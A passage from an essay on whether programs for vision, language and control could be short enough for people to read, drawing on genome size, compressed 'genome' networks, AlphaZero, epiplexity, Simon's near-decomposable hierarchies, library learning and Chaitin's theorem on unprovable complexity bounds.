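The human genome is a short description that does run. Lillicrap and Kording put it at 6 billion bits, and 3.3 billion letters at 2 bits each make 6.6 billion. *Lost in translation* compares the genome with an estimate of 10¹⁴ bits for the synapses, the connections between brain cells, but that estimate allows only one bit per synapse. *A Theory of Natural Intelligence* (von der Malsburg, Stadelmann and Grewe, 2022) allows 33 bits per synapse, enough to identify the cell at the other end. The total is then 3.3 × 10¹⁵ bits, or 500,000 times the size of the genome.

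The human genome therefore can't list the brain's connections. (The genome of the worm *C. elegans* could, as Zador (2019) notes in *A critique of pure learning*, because the worm has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses.) *Lost in translation* concludes that much of the brain's functional architecture must differ from person to person, while von der Malsburg and colleagues conclude that the wiring must be highly regular. Both may be right, since simple rules could lay down a regular pattern and leave the details to chance and experience. A program could use a random-number generator for the chance details, adding almost nothing to its length, but it would have to store whatever experience had added.

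Von der Malsburg and colleagues propose that the rules are those of network self-organisation. For example, nerve fibres from the eye first reach their targets in the brain in more or less random order. Their activity then strengthens some connections and weakens others, which changes the activity, and the cycle repeats until the fibres form an orderly map of the retina. Biologists have studied this case closely, but the idea that the same process wires the whole brain is a hypothesis, and the recognition systems built on it so far are simple.

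Von der Malsburg and colleagues also cite an estimate that people add only 1 to 2 bits a second to permanent memory, which is 2.5 to 5 billion bits over eighty years. Adding the whole genome gives less than 12 billion bits for an adult who can see, talk and act. Reading that much would take almost seventy working years at the slowest rate in the earlier table. If only a tenth of the genome mattered to the brain, the inherited part would take about four years to read. These totals are much smaller than estimates based on the number of synapses, and they are the best evidence that all three abilities together have a description of moderate length. But the memory estimate may leave out how experience gradually tunes the visual system.

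The total also leaves out the interpreter, as in the is_cat example. A genome builds a brain only inside a living cell, and it relies on the cell's chemistry for much of the process. A fair count would add a program that simulates this chemistry. That program might be short, but it would be extremely slow. A genome is also hardly a readable program. Biologists have had most of the human sequence since the early 2000s, but nobody can work out from it how a person recognises a face.

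Von der Malsburg and colleagues think the environment is simple too, and that a virtual-reality program of a few gigabytes could reproduce what a small child sees. Three gigabytes is 24 billion bits, about twice the total for the adult brain, so "simple" here means simple compared with the synapses. Such a program would also only draw the scene, which is easier than recognising what is in it.

If a compact program for seeing exists, it may be very hard to find. Zador attributes the genome's wiring rules to hundreds of millions of years of selection among "countless quadrillions of individuals". Evolution works without gradients, though, and gradients make it practical to train large networks.

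### Small networks that generate larger ones

Zador's group at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory used gradients to search for compact wiring rules directly. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) gave every neuron in an ordinary network a short binary label. A much smaller network, the "genome", took the labels of two neurons and returned the weight of the connection between them. They trained the large network briefly on its task, trained the small one to reproduce the resulting weights, and replaced the large network's weights with the small one's output. They repeated this cycle, 500 times for the image tasks, and then tested the generated network before any further training.

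The table gives their results, with lengths calculated at 16 bits a number.

| Task | Weights in the large network | Numbers in the "genome" | Length of the "genome" in bits | Performance before learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,973 | 32,000 | 94% correct (98% after normal training) |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 613 | 9,800 | 79% correct |
| Small photographs in ten categories | 1,369,738 | 14,958 | 239,000 | 76% correct (89% after normal training) |
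| BeamRider, a video game | 3.3 million | about 900 | 15,000 | nearly as good as after training |
| HalfCheetah, a simulated running animal | 6,092 | about 1,200 | 20,000 | close to its final level |

The compression ratios range from 4.9 for the cheetah to more than 3,500 for BeamRider, though the "genomes" for these two tasks are almost the same size. The ratio seems to depend mostly on how oversized the original network was. The absolute lengths are more informative, and they are tiny. The programs are also fast because each weight takes one small calculation, so a short description doesn't have to be slow for these tasks.

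The losses are larger in relative terms. Errors tripled on the digits, from 2% to 6%, and more than doubled on the photographs, from 11% to 24%. A strict error tolerance would require a longer program. Both tests also used only ten categories, while people know about 30,000, although Shuvaev and colleagues report excellent compression on two larger image collections.

Some of what the "genomes" captured was general. One trained on the photographs helped a network learn to read house numbers as much as directly copying all the weights did. Simulated cheetahs trained in the normal way often learned to tumble or slide on their backs, while those grown from a "genome" ran conventionally and adapted faster when gravity increased by half. But the digit "genome" slightly slowed learning on pictures of clothing.

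At the slowest reading rate, a person could read the whole "genome" for the photographs in under three hours. They would learn almost nothing from it, because it is 14,958 unexplained numbers that generate more than a million others. Steps 1 to 3 of the argument against readable programs assume that length is the obstacle, but these programs are opaque even though they are short enough to read.

### AlphaZero and logical depth

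The short training code that Lillicrap and Kording describe produces nothing without data, so it is not a readable program for vision on its own. The photograph collection that Shuvaev and colleagues used has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, or about 1.5 billion bits uncompressed. Their full network needs about 22 million bits, so the code and data together are almost seventy times as long as the network they produce.

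AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, avoids this objection because it needs no human data. Given the rules of a game such as chess, it plays against itself and trains a network on the results. Finzi and colleagues use it as a test case. The rules take a few hundred bytes and the learning algorithm is short, but the trained network has tens of millions of weights and plays better than any human. At 16 bits each, even 20 million weights take 320 million bits. Rules and training code of 100 kilobytes, a generous allowance, take 800,000 bits. With a fixed random seed, this short program can reproduce every weight, so the Kolmogorov complexity of the weights is at most about 1/400 of their apparent length.

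Nobody can read those weights, yet they have a short description, so opacity isn't evidence that a network lacks one. Unlike Shannon's search, this description is also practical to run, since it finishes after thousands of hours on Google's specialised chips. Anyone willing to wait that long has a readable program that plays exactly as the network does. But reading the program doesn't show why the network gives up a knight on move 20, or whether it has a weakness that an opponent could exploit. To find out, a reader would have to run the training and examine the weights.

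Charles Bennett's *logical depth* measures what such a short description leaves out. The depth of a string x is the running time of the fastest program that prints it and is nearly as short as possible:

depth of x = fewest steps in which a program of at most K(x) + s bits prints x

Without the allowance of s bits, a program that was one bit shorter but took a million times as long would set the depth. A string of coin tosses is shallow because a program that simply contains the string is almost the shortest that can produce it. A repetitive string is shallow too. A deep string has a short description, but producing the string from that description takes a long computation. AlphaZero's weights are probably deep, unless someone finds a shortcut through the training.

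AlphaZero can generate its own experience because the rules of chess are a complete simulator of the game and take little compute to run. Nothing comparable exists for the other tasks. For early vision, the nearest equivalent is von der Malsburg and colleagues' nursery program, at tens of billions of bits. Conversation is harder, because the program would have to simulate the people it talked to. Control falls between the two. The cheetah runs in a small physics simulator, but an agent that has to work in any household would need a simulator of households.

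### Structure that a limited observer can extract

Kolmogorov complexity treats AlphaZero's rules and its finished network as nearly the same amount of information, which misses most of what a reader cares about. Finzi and colleagues propose *epiplexity*, short for "epistemic complexity", as a measure for observers with limited computing power. They consider every program P that can assign a probability to the data X within T steps, and choose the one that minimises

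|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of bits needed to encode the data using the program's predictions. For the best program, the first term is the epiplexity, S_T, and the second is the time-bounded entropy, H_T. Roughly, S_T measures the structure that the observer can learn, and H_T measures what still looks random.

Coin tosses have almost no epiplexity, because a very short program that treats every outcome as equally likely predicts them as well as any program can. The output of a good pseudorandom generator with an unknown seed also has almost none. A short, fast program produces that output, so its time-bounded complexity is low, but an observer who can't recover the seed learns nothing from it.

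Finzi and colleagues showed how much epiplexity can vary by training language models to predict the state of a 64-cell row in a cellular automaton after 48 updates. They compared three update rules, each specified by 8 bits. Under rule 15, the models soon predicted almost perfectly and had little to learn. Under rule 30, they made no progress, so all the information in the data counted as entropy. Under rule 54, they kept improving slowly as they learned partial regularities, and epiplexity was high. The length of a generating rule is therefore a poor guide to how long a fast predictor has to be.

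They found the same asymmetry in records of chess games as in the murder mystery. When the moves came before the final position, a model could predict the position by following the moves. If the position came first, the model had to infer how the players reached it, and at larger training budgets it learned more structure from the same games than it did with the moves first.

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from the training of neural networks. They imagine a sender and a receiver who start with identical untrained networks. The sender transmits the training data in batches, and each batch takes as many bits as the network's loss on it. Both sides then train on that batch, which keeps their networks identical. By the end the receiver has the data and the trained network, and the total number of bits sent is the area under the loss curve.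 Subtracting the bits needed to send the same data with the trained network leaves the area between the loss curve and the final loss, which is the estimate of how much the network learned.

When loss falls towards its floor as (D₀/d)^β after d tokens, the area for a dataset of D tokens is

S ≈ β/(1 − β) × D₀^β × D^(1−β)

A token is a piece of a word in text and a pixel or an image code in pictures. The constants β and D₀ come from measured learning curves. The table shows the formula's results, in bits, for a trillion tokens of each kind of data, assuming very large networks and no limit on training compute.

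| Data | Estimated epiplexity, billions of bits | Working years to read, at the slowest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 90 | 530 |
| Images, as 32 × 32 codes | 14 | 80 |
| Video, as codes | 7.5 | 45 |
| Images, as 32 × 32 pixels | 5 | 30 |
| Images, as 8 × 8 pixels | 1.3 | 8 |

Finzi and colleagues' own comparison, at about the training budget of the language model Llama 3 70B, also puts text first. In a smaller experiment with 5 billion tokens of each, text had the most epiplexity, chess came next and small images had the least. More than 99% of the information in the images was random, mostly the exact values of individual pixels. (For the rows that use codes, the network that turns images into codes would add to the length.)

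Subtracting the description length of the data was originally a heuristic for these estimates, but *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves that, apart from a correction term, the result is an upper bound on a description length for the trained weights. That length assumes the reader already has the training inputs and knows which weights the training method tends to produce, so it doesn't include everything needed to specify the weights starting from basic arithmetic.

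A newer method gives shorter codes. In *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026), a student network generates possible training examples for itself, and a teacher network chooses among them. The student can be rebuilt from a record of those choices alone, which takes few bits when the two networks nearly agree. Text again scored highest, followed by images, while random and repetitive strings both scored low.

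Finzi and colleagues found that the loss-curve estimate is typically several times larger than the newer one. If that ratio holds for a trillion tokens, the figure for text falls to perhaps 20 or 30 billion bits, which would still take more than a century to read. Further reductions are likely because, as Qiu and colleagues note, their code only grows during training, even when the network forgets what it learned earlier.

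These numbers suggest that a program that predicts text as well as a large model, in comparable time, has to contain far more than a person could read. But the length depends on how much text the program has to predict. Storing a rare fact is worthwhile only if it saves more bits than it takes up, and this is true of fewer facts in a smaller dataset. For 10 billion tokens of text, the same formula gives 3.3 billion bits, or about twenty years of reading. A program that has to cover only part of the long tail could be shorter still.

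The figures are less informative about vision, because they measure what it takes to predict pixels, while a recogniser has to predict only the label. Finzi and colleagues define a conditional version of the measure, in which the program is given the image as input, but their figures for photographs are for predicting the pixels. The higher figure for text than for images therefore doesn't show that conversation needs a longer program than recognition. The figures also don't cover control, where the agent's actions determine what data it sees.

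All these estimates come from trained networks, and training can miss a short program that exists. Finzi and colleagues observed this with the cellular automaton rule 54. Some of their models predicted the row of cells after 64 updates directly, while others wrote out 16 states along the way, one every four updates. At low computing budgets the direct models did better, and they learned more about the automaton's moving patterns and collisions as the budget grew. Past a certain budget the step-by-step models suddenly overtook them, and the estimated program length dropped sharply, probably because the step-by-step models had found the simple rule and were applying it. Results from the smaller budgets alone would have suggested that the task needed a long program. Finzi and colleagues consider this an unusual case and expect that, within any realistic range, larger budgets will reveal more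 structure in natural data, not less.

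## The case that a long program can still be understood in parts

Finzi and colleagues' estimate for text is a program of 90 billion bits, which would take one person more than 500 working years to read at the slowest rate. But people rarely read long documents from beginning to end. An accountant who needs the penalty for late filing looks up one section of the tax code. If people can read programs the same way, total length is the wrong measure, because a reader needs only the parts that bear on a question. People who hold this view need to reject only step 4 of the argument. In Lipton's terms, they think the program would be decomposable but not simulatable.

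### Nearly decomposable systems

Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, gave an early and influential account of why complex things might divide into parts that can be understood separately. Simon, who studied organisations and worked on early AI, observed that complex systems are often hierarchies, in which each part has smaller parts of its own. Organs are made of tissues, which are made of cells, and books have chapters, sections and sentences.

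One of Simon's examples is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between the rooms are good insulators, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at very different temperatures, those in any one room will have nearly the same temperature after a few hours, but the rooms will still differ. After several days, the whole building will be at almost one temperature. Over a few hours, the rooms have almost no effect on each other. Over days, a room affects its neighbours only through its average temperature, so one thermometer per room is enough to describe the building. Simon calls systems of this kind *nearly decomposable*.

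A well-organised program could have the same property. Each module might do complicated work internally, but the rest of the program would depend only on a short statement of what the module does. This statement, called the interface, corresponds to the thermometer reading.

Simon concedes that only a tiny fraction of conceivable systems are nearly decomposable, but he thinks such systems are common in nature because they are quicker to build. He illustrates this with two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Whenever the telephone interrupts Tempus, his unfinished watch falls to pieces. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, combines ten of these into a larger unit, and makes a watch from ten larger units, so he loses only a few parts' work when interrupted. If there is a 1% chance of interruption each time a watchmaker adds a part, Simon estimates that Tempus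 takes about 4,000 times as long to finish a watch, though an exact calculation gives about 2,000. Evolution also builds on what is already stable, so Simon expects most complex living things to be hierarchies.

This is a weaker reason to expect parts in a neural network, because training adjusts all the weights together and interrupting it need not undo any progress. Only experiments on trained networks can show whether they have such parts. Simon also suggested that if some important systems are complex without being hierarchical, people may largely fail to observe or understand them. The systems people do understand would then be hierarchical even if many others were not. Systems that solve Marr's Type 2 problems, through many processes acting at once, may be among the non-hierarchical ones.

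### Reading a million modules

Suppose that a program has a million basic modules in groups of ten, with those groups themselves in groups of ten, and so on up to a single top module. The tree is six levels deep. To find out why the program did something, a reader starts at the top, reads the interfaces of the ten modules below, picks the one responsible, and repeats the process from there. Reaching a basic module takes six choices among ten, or 60 interfaces. With N basic modules and b branches at each node, the general formula is

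interfaces read = b × log N / log b

There are about 1.1 million modules, including those that hold the groups together. If each has 1,000 characters of code, reading the whole program would take eight and a half working years at the speed Suzuki and Wang assume. If an interface takes 200 characters, a single trace takes about 17 minutes, with 11 for the interfaces and 6 for the code of the seven modules along the path. The shape of the tree also matters, because the reader would face a million interfaces at once if all the basic modules sat directly under the top one.

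The short trace works only if every interface is true and modules have little effect on each other except through their interfaces. If 1% of interfaces are false, the chance that all 60 in a trace are true is 0.99⁶⁰, or 55%, so 45% of traces include at least one false statement. If 0.1% are false, 6% of traces do.

Hidden interactions can make a program even harder to understand in parts. One module might change a stored value that a distant module relies on, without this appearing in either interface. Suppose each module depends in this way on an average of c others, scattered at random through the program. The reader then has to read those modules, and the ones they depend on in turn. If c is below 1, the reader has to read an average of 7/(1 − c) modules instead of seven. If c is above 1, the reader usually has to read a large share of the program.

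| Hidden links per module | Modules to read | Time for one trace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 17 minutes |
| 0.5 | 14 | 24 minutes |
| 0.9 | 70 | 75 minutes |
| 0.99 | 700 | 11 hours |
| 2 | about 885,000 | almost 7 working years |

Simon's "empty world hypothesis" is that most things barely affect most other things. A program can be understood in parts only if this is true of the program as well as the world, and the table shows how quickly the benefit of reading in parts disappears when it isn't.

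An interface can also be roughly right. Poggio (2025), in *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation*, gives a limit on how errors build up when L modules run in sequence. If each module's description is off by at most ε, and no module magnifies a difference in its input by more than a factor of K, then

total error ≤ ε × (1 + K + K² + … + K^(L−1))

For six modules, each with an error of 0.01, the total error is at most 0.06 when K is 1 but can reach 0.63 when K is 2. These are worst cases, but they show that good approximations of every part can add up to a poor description of the whole.

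### When shared parts make a program shorter

Dividing a program into modules makes it easier to navigate but doesn't necessarily make it shorter. If a routine of s bits appears in k places, a programmer can write it once and call it k times. When each call takes q bits, the saving is

(k − 1) × s − k × q

Writing a 1,000-bit routine once and calling it ten times, at 50 bits per call, saves 8,500 bits compared with writing it out each time. If the routine is used only once, the call adds 50 bits. Each call also has to identify its routine, which takes about 10 bits in a library of a thousand routines and 20 in a library of a million, so adding routines makes every call a little longer.

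Simon uses an eight-by-eight grid of letters to show how repetition can shorten a description. The full grid takes 64 symbols, but because it contains repeated blocks, a description that defines each block once needs only 35. Arbitrary facts, such as what balloons are made of, have no such repetition, so giving each one its own module doesn't shorten the program. An index still lets a reader find the entry for balloons without reading the others. This matters particularly for language, if most of the program's length comes from facts about the world.

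Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, turn the contrast between reusable parts and arbitrary tables into a measure. They start with a set of data Z, such as a network's internal responses to many photographs. They assume that the shortest program for Z first writes a "sentence" of symbols for each item and then translates the sentences into the data. If W is the full set of sentences, the compositionality of the data is

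C(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z | W)

The ratio is high when a simple translation rule turns the sentences into rich data. Suppose that every sentence has three words from a vocabulary of 100. If each sentence has an arbitrary meaning, the rule needs a table with a million entries. If each word contributes its own meaning, a hundred entries are enough. (An idiom such as "kick the bucket" needs an entry to itself.)

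In one experiment, researchers trained pairs of AI agents to communicate about objects. After ordinary training, the agents' language scored 1, the lowest possible value, meaning the link between sentences and objects was arbitrary. The score rose when the researchers periodically reset the agents and taught them the previous generation's language, a process that favours languages that are easy to learn. Training for the task alone therefore does not necessarily produce reusable parts.

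Nobody can compute the measure exactly, because it is built from Kolmogorov complexities. For real data, Elmoznino and colleagues estimated only a version in which the sentences are given. The symbols that best compress a network's responses may also stand for things people have no words for.

### Library learning

Library learning is the automatic search for shared routines. DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, built a library from the solutions to small programming problems and used it to make later problems easier to solve. Its successors apply library learning to ordinary software.

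Kovačič, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design*, built Librarian, a system that puts similar programs in small groups and has a language model propose eight ways of rewriting each group around shared routines. It then keeps the version with the shortest description, provided the programs pass at least as many tests as before. On collections of 30 programs from coding contests, Librarian cut description length by 47%. Each library had about ten routines. Programs called each routine five times on average, but 38% of the routines were used only once. By the formula above, a routine used only once makes the code slightly longer.

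The 47% reduction is partly a result of how they measured length. They counted the bits that a language model with 7 billion weights needs to encode the code, so anything the model can already predict adds little to the length, much as calling is_cat adds little in a language that includes it. Counted in tokens, the programs shrank by 34%. Contest problems also draw on many of the same algorithms, which makes their solutions unusually easy to compress. When Kovačič and colleagues asked coding agents from early 2025 to reorganise whole repositories around a shared library, the code grew to between 1.2 and 9.1 times its original description length in the cases they report. An agent might write a library, import it, and then write the same routines again instead of calling them.

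Newer agents do better with more guidance. In *Super Library Agent* (Sung, Lee and colleagues, 2026), agents built sets of eight websites one after another while maintaining a shared library. The total code was only 9% shorter than when agents built each site separately, and 5% shorter for sets of four AI research programs. The researchers then asked for a policy change that affected several of the websites. Agents working on the separate sites added 936 lines, while an agent working with the shared library added 256, 24 of them in the library. The sites worked about equally well afterwards.

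The library made the code slightly shorter but cut the lines needed for a shared change by 73%, which supports the idea that total length is a poor guide to how easy a program is to work with. This is only indirect evidence about reading, and Sung and colleagues acknowledge that their measures don't fully capture how easy code is to understand. They also warn that one faulty edit to a shared routine affects every site that uses it. A simpler version of their system also shortened the code, but the share of complexity in the most tangled functions rose from 10% to 16%, so shortening a program can make its parts harder to read. Websites share menus and forms because their designers wanted similar features, so the results are weak evidence of how much repetition there is in vision or conversation.

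### Small parts and recognisable parts

In one sense, every practical program has small parts. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call a function of d inputs *compositionally sparse* if it can be built from smaller functions that each have only a few inputs, and the number of these smaller functions grows no faster than a polynomial in d. For example, eight numbers can be multiplied together using seven multiplications with two inputs each. They prove that every function a computer can calculate in polynomial time is compositionally sparse. The proof unrolls the computation into a circuit, which is possible because each step depends on only a few stored symbols. In Poggio's version, no part has more than three inputs.

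The theorem applies to any reasonably fast program for seeing or talking, including a trained network. But the parts it guarantees are logic gates, which compute things like "A and B". Reading a network as billions of gates would be no easier than reading its weights. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the parts interact weakly. A tree of two-input gates only twenty levels deep can make one output depend on a million inputs. Cipher designers deliberately combine simple operations so that each bit of the input affects the whole output.

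The same function can also be divided into parts in many ways. Danhofer and colleagues say it is an open question which division a network learns, and finding a useful one may be hard. They cite a 1986 result that, under a standard assumption in cryptography, no efficient method can learn every small circuit from examples of its inputs and outputs. Learning is much easier if someone supplies separate examples for each part, but that person must already know what the parts are.

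A reader needs parts that match concepts people already have. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposes in his *natural abstraction hypothesis* that the information about a system that matters far away from it usually fits into a much smaller summary, and that people and many other kinds of learner arrive at roughly the same summaries. The average temperature of one of Simon's rooms is one such summary, and Wentworth thinks everyday concepts such as "tree" are too. If he is right, a machine-written program might naturally divide into modules that people recognise, with short, accurate interfaces. The hypothesis is still a conjecture, and a summary that works at a distance may leave out details on which rare cases depend. Lillicrap and Kording's doubts about summarising a brain as if it were a gas also apply here.

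### Names that hide the problem

A program can look readable just because its modules have good names. In a 1976 essay, *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, the AI researcher Drew McDermott complained about programmers who called a procedure UNDERSTAND and then assumed it understood something. He suggested renaming it G0034 and seeing whether they could still convince anyone. The same complaint applies to is_cat. A vision program might have a tree of modules with names like find_outline and find_fur, with nearly all the difficulty inside find_fur. A trace through 60 interfaces would end at a module that took billions of bits to write out, or at a call to a neural network.

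Defenders of modules can reply that interfaces are supposed to hide what is inside. That is harmless if a reader can check an interface without reading the code behind it. For example, a sorting routine should return the same items in increasing order, and anyone can check that on any list. But the only general way to check "this picture contains a cat" is to ask a person. In Marr's terms, a good interface needs a Type 1 theory, which separates what a system computes from how. If separating a figure from its background is a Type 2 problem, one with no such theory, the module that does it may have no short, accurate interface.

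Testing can partly make up for this. If a module is right about all of 3,000 randomly chosen pictures, its user can be 95% confident that it is wrong about fewer than one in a thousand pictures of the same kind. That may be within the accepted tolerance, but the test gives no assurance about unusual pictures or pictures designed to fool the module.

How easily people can check the parts of a long program depends on the task. In control, they can often check a step by its result, such as whether the gripper is holding the cup, even if the code for gripping any cup is very long. In language, a linguist can check whether a module has found the verb, but no comparable check exists for whether a reply is tactful. In vision, people can easily judge the final answer but may not be able to state simply what the earlier steps should produce.

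### Questions about one part and about the whole

Suzuki and Wang reply that a long but regular explanation must have a short equivalent. This answers a reader who wants to take in the whole explanation, but not one who needs only a part. A telephone directory with a million entries has no short equivalent if the numbers are close to random. A reader can still find any entry in about twenty steps by repeatedly halving the range to search, because the names are in order.

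Their impossibility theorem also covers explanations of what a system does with a single input, so it might seem to apply to this reader too. For an input x and an output y, it states that, apart from a constant and a small logarithmic term,

bits of surprise at y + bits in the explanation ≥ conditional complexity of y given x

The surprise is low when the system gave y a high probability. But a program can always print y directly, so the conditional complexity of y is never much more than the length of y. A reply of 1,000 characters is about 1,300 bits long at 1.3 bits a character. For a single case, the theorem therefore never requires an explanation much longer than the answer. An explanation that short may repeat the answer without giving a reason, so length is not the main obstacle for single cases. Suzuki and Wang themselves recommend explaining only the parts of a system's behaviour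 that matter for its use.

Some questions do concern the whole program. A reader can find out why a self-driving car braked by following one path through the modules, but checking whether it will ever fail to brake for a child means ruling out a failure on every path, and reading 60 interfaces is not enough to do that.

Parts can still help if people can check them separately. Simon gives the example of a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. Opening it by trial and error takes about 50 billion billion attempts on average, but only 500 if each dial clicks at its correct setting. Similarly, a thousand people could divide up the million-module program and read it in about two working days, each checking that their modules do what their interfaces specify. Some 530 people could read a program of 90 billion bits in a year. Such checks would settle the question about the car only if no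 module affected another outside its interface, and if the interfaces together implied that the car always brakes. One of those interfaces would have to specify which images contain a child, which is the same problem as is_cat.

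## Whether a minimum length can be proved

Writing a short program for a task proves that one exists. The 4,096-byte chess programs show that strong chess takes no more than about 33,000 bits, plus a compiler. But Step 1 of the argument against readable programs needs a proof that every program below some length fails. Such a proof has to rule out programs that nobody has written, including those based on ideas that nobody has had.

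*Around Kolmogorov complexity* (Shen, 2015) describes a procedure for finding upper limits on K(x), the length of the shortest program that prints the string x. A computer runs every program up to a certain length for a limited time, keeps the shortest one that prints x, and then repeats this with more time. The length of the program it keeps eventually falls to K(x). But nobody can tell when this has happened, because a shorter program may still be running and may yet print x. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs will eventually stop.

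### Most functions have no short program

The counting argument for strings also works for functions. Suppose a task is to answer yes or no about objects with fifty yes-or-no features. There are 2⁵⁰ (about 1.1 × 10¹⁵) combinations of features, and a function for the task amounts to a list with one answer for each. Fewer than one function in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than its list. Almost every such function therefore needs a program far too long for anyone to read.

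As with strings, there are exceptions, such as the function that answers "yes" when an even number of the features are present, which has a one-line program. The tasks that interest people are also not random choices from the set of all functions. Someone who had seen a billion of a typical function's answers would still have to guess the next one. Trained networks can label photographs they have never seen, so recognising photographs is one of the exceptions. The count does not show how short its program might be.

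### Chaitin's theorem

Proving a large lower limit for one particular string runs into a version of Berry's paradox. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) explains the paradox using syllables. Only finitely many phrases have twenty syllables or fewer, so some whole numbers have no description that short, and one of those numbers is the smallest. But the phrase "the smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less" describes that number in nineteen syllables. In the early 1970s, Chaitin turned this paradox into a theorem by replacing descriptions with programs.

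The theorem is about formal theories, which are fixed lists of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving further statements. Set theory is the standard example, and nearly all of mathematics can be carried out in it. Chaitin showed that for any such theory, if everything it proves is true, there is a number c such that the theory can't prove "K(x) > c" for any string x, even though all but a finite number of strings have a complexity above c.

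To see why, suppose that set theory could prove that some string has a complexity of more than a million bits. We could then write a program that does the following:

1. Generate all possible proofs in order of length, and check each one.
2. Stop at the first valid proof of a statement "K(x) > n" in which n is at least 1,000,000.
3. Print x.

The search program has to contain the axioms, a proof checker and the number 1,000,000, which takes 20 bits. Shen roughly estimates that 100,000 bits are enough for the usual theories and programming languages. If set theory proved that some string has no program under a million bits, this program of about 100,000 bits would print such a string, and set theory would have proved something false. If set theory proves only truths, it therefore contains no such proof. The same reasoning applies to any bound n well above the length of the search program,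 because writing n into the program takes only about log₂ n bits.

Shen gives the example of writing down the results of a million coin tosses. The chance that the string has a complexity of 100,000 bits or less is below 1 in 10^270,000, yet neither arithmetic nor set theory can prove that its complexity is higher. *On Constructivity and the Rosser Property* (2016) adds that one can calculate a suitable limit from a theory's axioms, but no single algorithm can, for every such theory, name a string whose complexity is above that theory's limit.

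The theorem extends to tasks. If a theory proved that every program equivalent to some program p was longer than a million bits, the search program could find p and run it instead of printing it. The search program would then be a short equivalent of p, contradicting the proof. At the slowest rate in the earlier table, a person could read 100,000 bits in little more than an hour. Standard mathematics therefore can't prove, for any particular computable task, that the shortest program for it is too long for a person to read.

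Shen's figure of 100,000 depends on the programming language, and *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) notes that for any theory, a suitable choice of language makes the limit zero. Even in ordinary languages, the limit may be much lower than 100,000. bbchallenge's *Logical independence* lists Turing machines, which are very simple idealised computers, whose behaviour can't be settled from the standard axioms of set theory. The smallest known example had 7,910 states in May 2016 and 230 in October 2026, when Elliot Glazer found one with the help of ChatGPT. A two-symbol machine of 230 states takes about 4,500 bits to write down. This shows how little code can be enough to reach questions that the axioms leave open, though it isn't a bound on Chaitin's limit.

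Chaitin's theorem no longer applies if programs have to finish within a fixed time. In principle, someone could then prove a lower limit on program length by running every shorter program for the allowed number of steps and checking that none succeeds. But there are more 300-bit programs than atoms in the observable universe, so this is feasible only for very short programs. A useful proof for vision would need a way to rule out programs without running each one.

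### Short keys and patternless outputs

Cryptography gives a reason to doubt that a general shortcut exists. In the 1980s, Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali defined *pseudorandom functions*, in which a short secret key selects one function from a huge family. Anyone with the key can calculate the function's outputs quickly, but no practical test done without the key should be able to tell those outputs from coin tosses.

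Suppose someone uses such a function with a 256-bit key to label a million photographs "yes" or "no". A network trained on them could memorise the labels, but it would be right only half the time on new photographs. A compression program that had the photographs but not the key would need about a million bits to store the labels. Yet a program containing the cipher and its key would reproduce every label quickly, and it would be perhaps a few tens of thousands of bits long. Finding the key by trial and error could take 2²⁵⁶ attempts, or about 10⁷⁷.

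So data can have a short, fast program even if people find no pattern in them. The example also shows why lower limits are hard to prove even when running time is restricted. Suppose a quick test could correctly certify most patternless strings as having no short, fast program. It would never certify the output of a pseudorandom function, which does have such a program, so it could distinguish that output from patternless strings and break the cipher. Cryptographers assume that nobody can do this for well-designed ciphers.

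Photographs as a whole are unlike the output of a cipher, since networks do find patterns in them. But the rare cases that networks still get wrong might be separate facts, or they might follow a rule that nobody has found. That possibility doesn't make a hidden rule likely. People design ciphers to hide their keys, and there is no obvious reason why a rule for recognizing cats or holding conversations would be hidden in the same way.

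### What labelled data can force

Data can still give a lower limit if we make an assumption about how patternless they are. Suppose there are N inputs, each with one of k labels, and a program of L bits gets a fraction e of the labels wrong. The program and a list of corrections are together enough to rebuild every label. The list has to identify which answers are wrong, which takes at most N × h(e) bits, where

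h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

is the *binary entropy* of the error rate. It also has to give the right label for each wrong answer, chosen from the other k − 1. Since this is one way to describe the labels, it can't be shorter than the shortest way, so up to small terms

L ≥ K(labels | inputs) − N × [h(e) + e × log₂(k − 1)]

ImageNet, a standard collection for training and testing image recognition, has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. Each label takes log₂ 1,000 bits, or just under 10, so all the labels take at most about 12.8 million bits. If a program may be wrong on 10% of the photographs, locating its mistakes takes about 0.6 million bits and correcting them another 1.28 million. That leaves about 10.9 million bits, or 1.36 megabytes.

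| Share of labels the program may get wrong | Most that the labels can force, in millions of bits | In megabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.8 | 1.59 |
| 1% | 12.5 | 1.57 |
| 10% | 10.9 | 1.36 |
| 25% | 8.5 | 1.07 |

These labels could establish a minimum of at most 1.36 megabytes, and only if they were as patternless as coin tosses even to someone who has the photographs. If a short program can predict most of the labels, K(labels | inputs) is far smaller and the minimum may be zero. By Chaitin's theorem, nobody can prove that K(labels | inputs) is above about 100,000 bits, and the corrections alone come to almost 1.9 million bits. The formula therefore gives no positive minimum for ImageNet at this error rate unless we assume something that standard mathematics can't prove.

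A program that works on new photographs might have to be much longer than 1.36 megabytes, but that can't be proved from these labels. With the photographs in a known order, a program could meet the 10% tolerance by memorising nine-tenths of the labels, which takes 1.44 megabytes, but it would be useless on any other photograph. ImageNet also has labelling mistakes, which count towards K(labels | inputs) although a good recogniser doesn't need to reproduce them.

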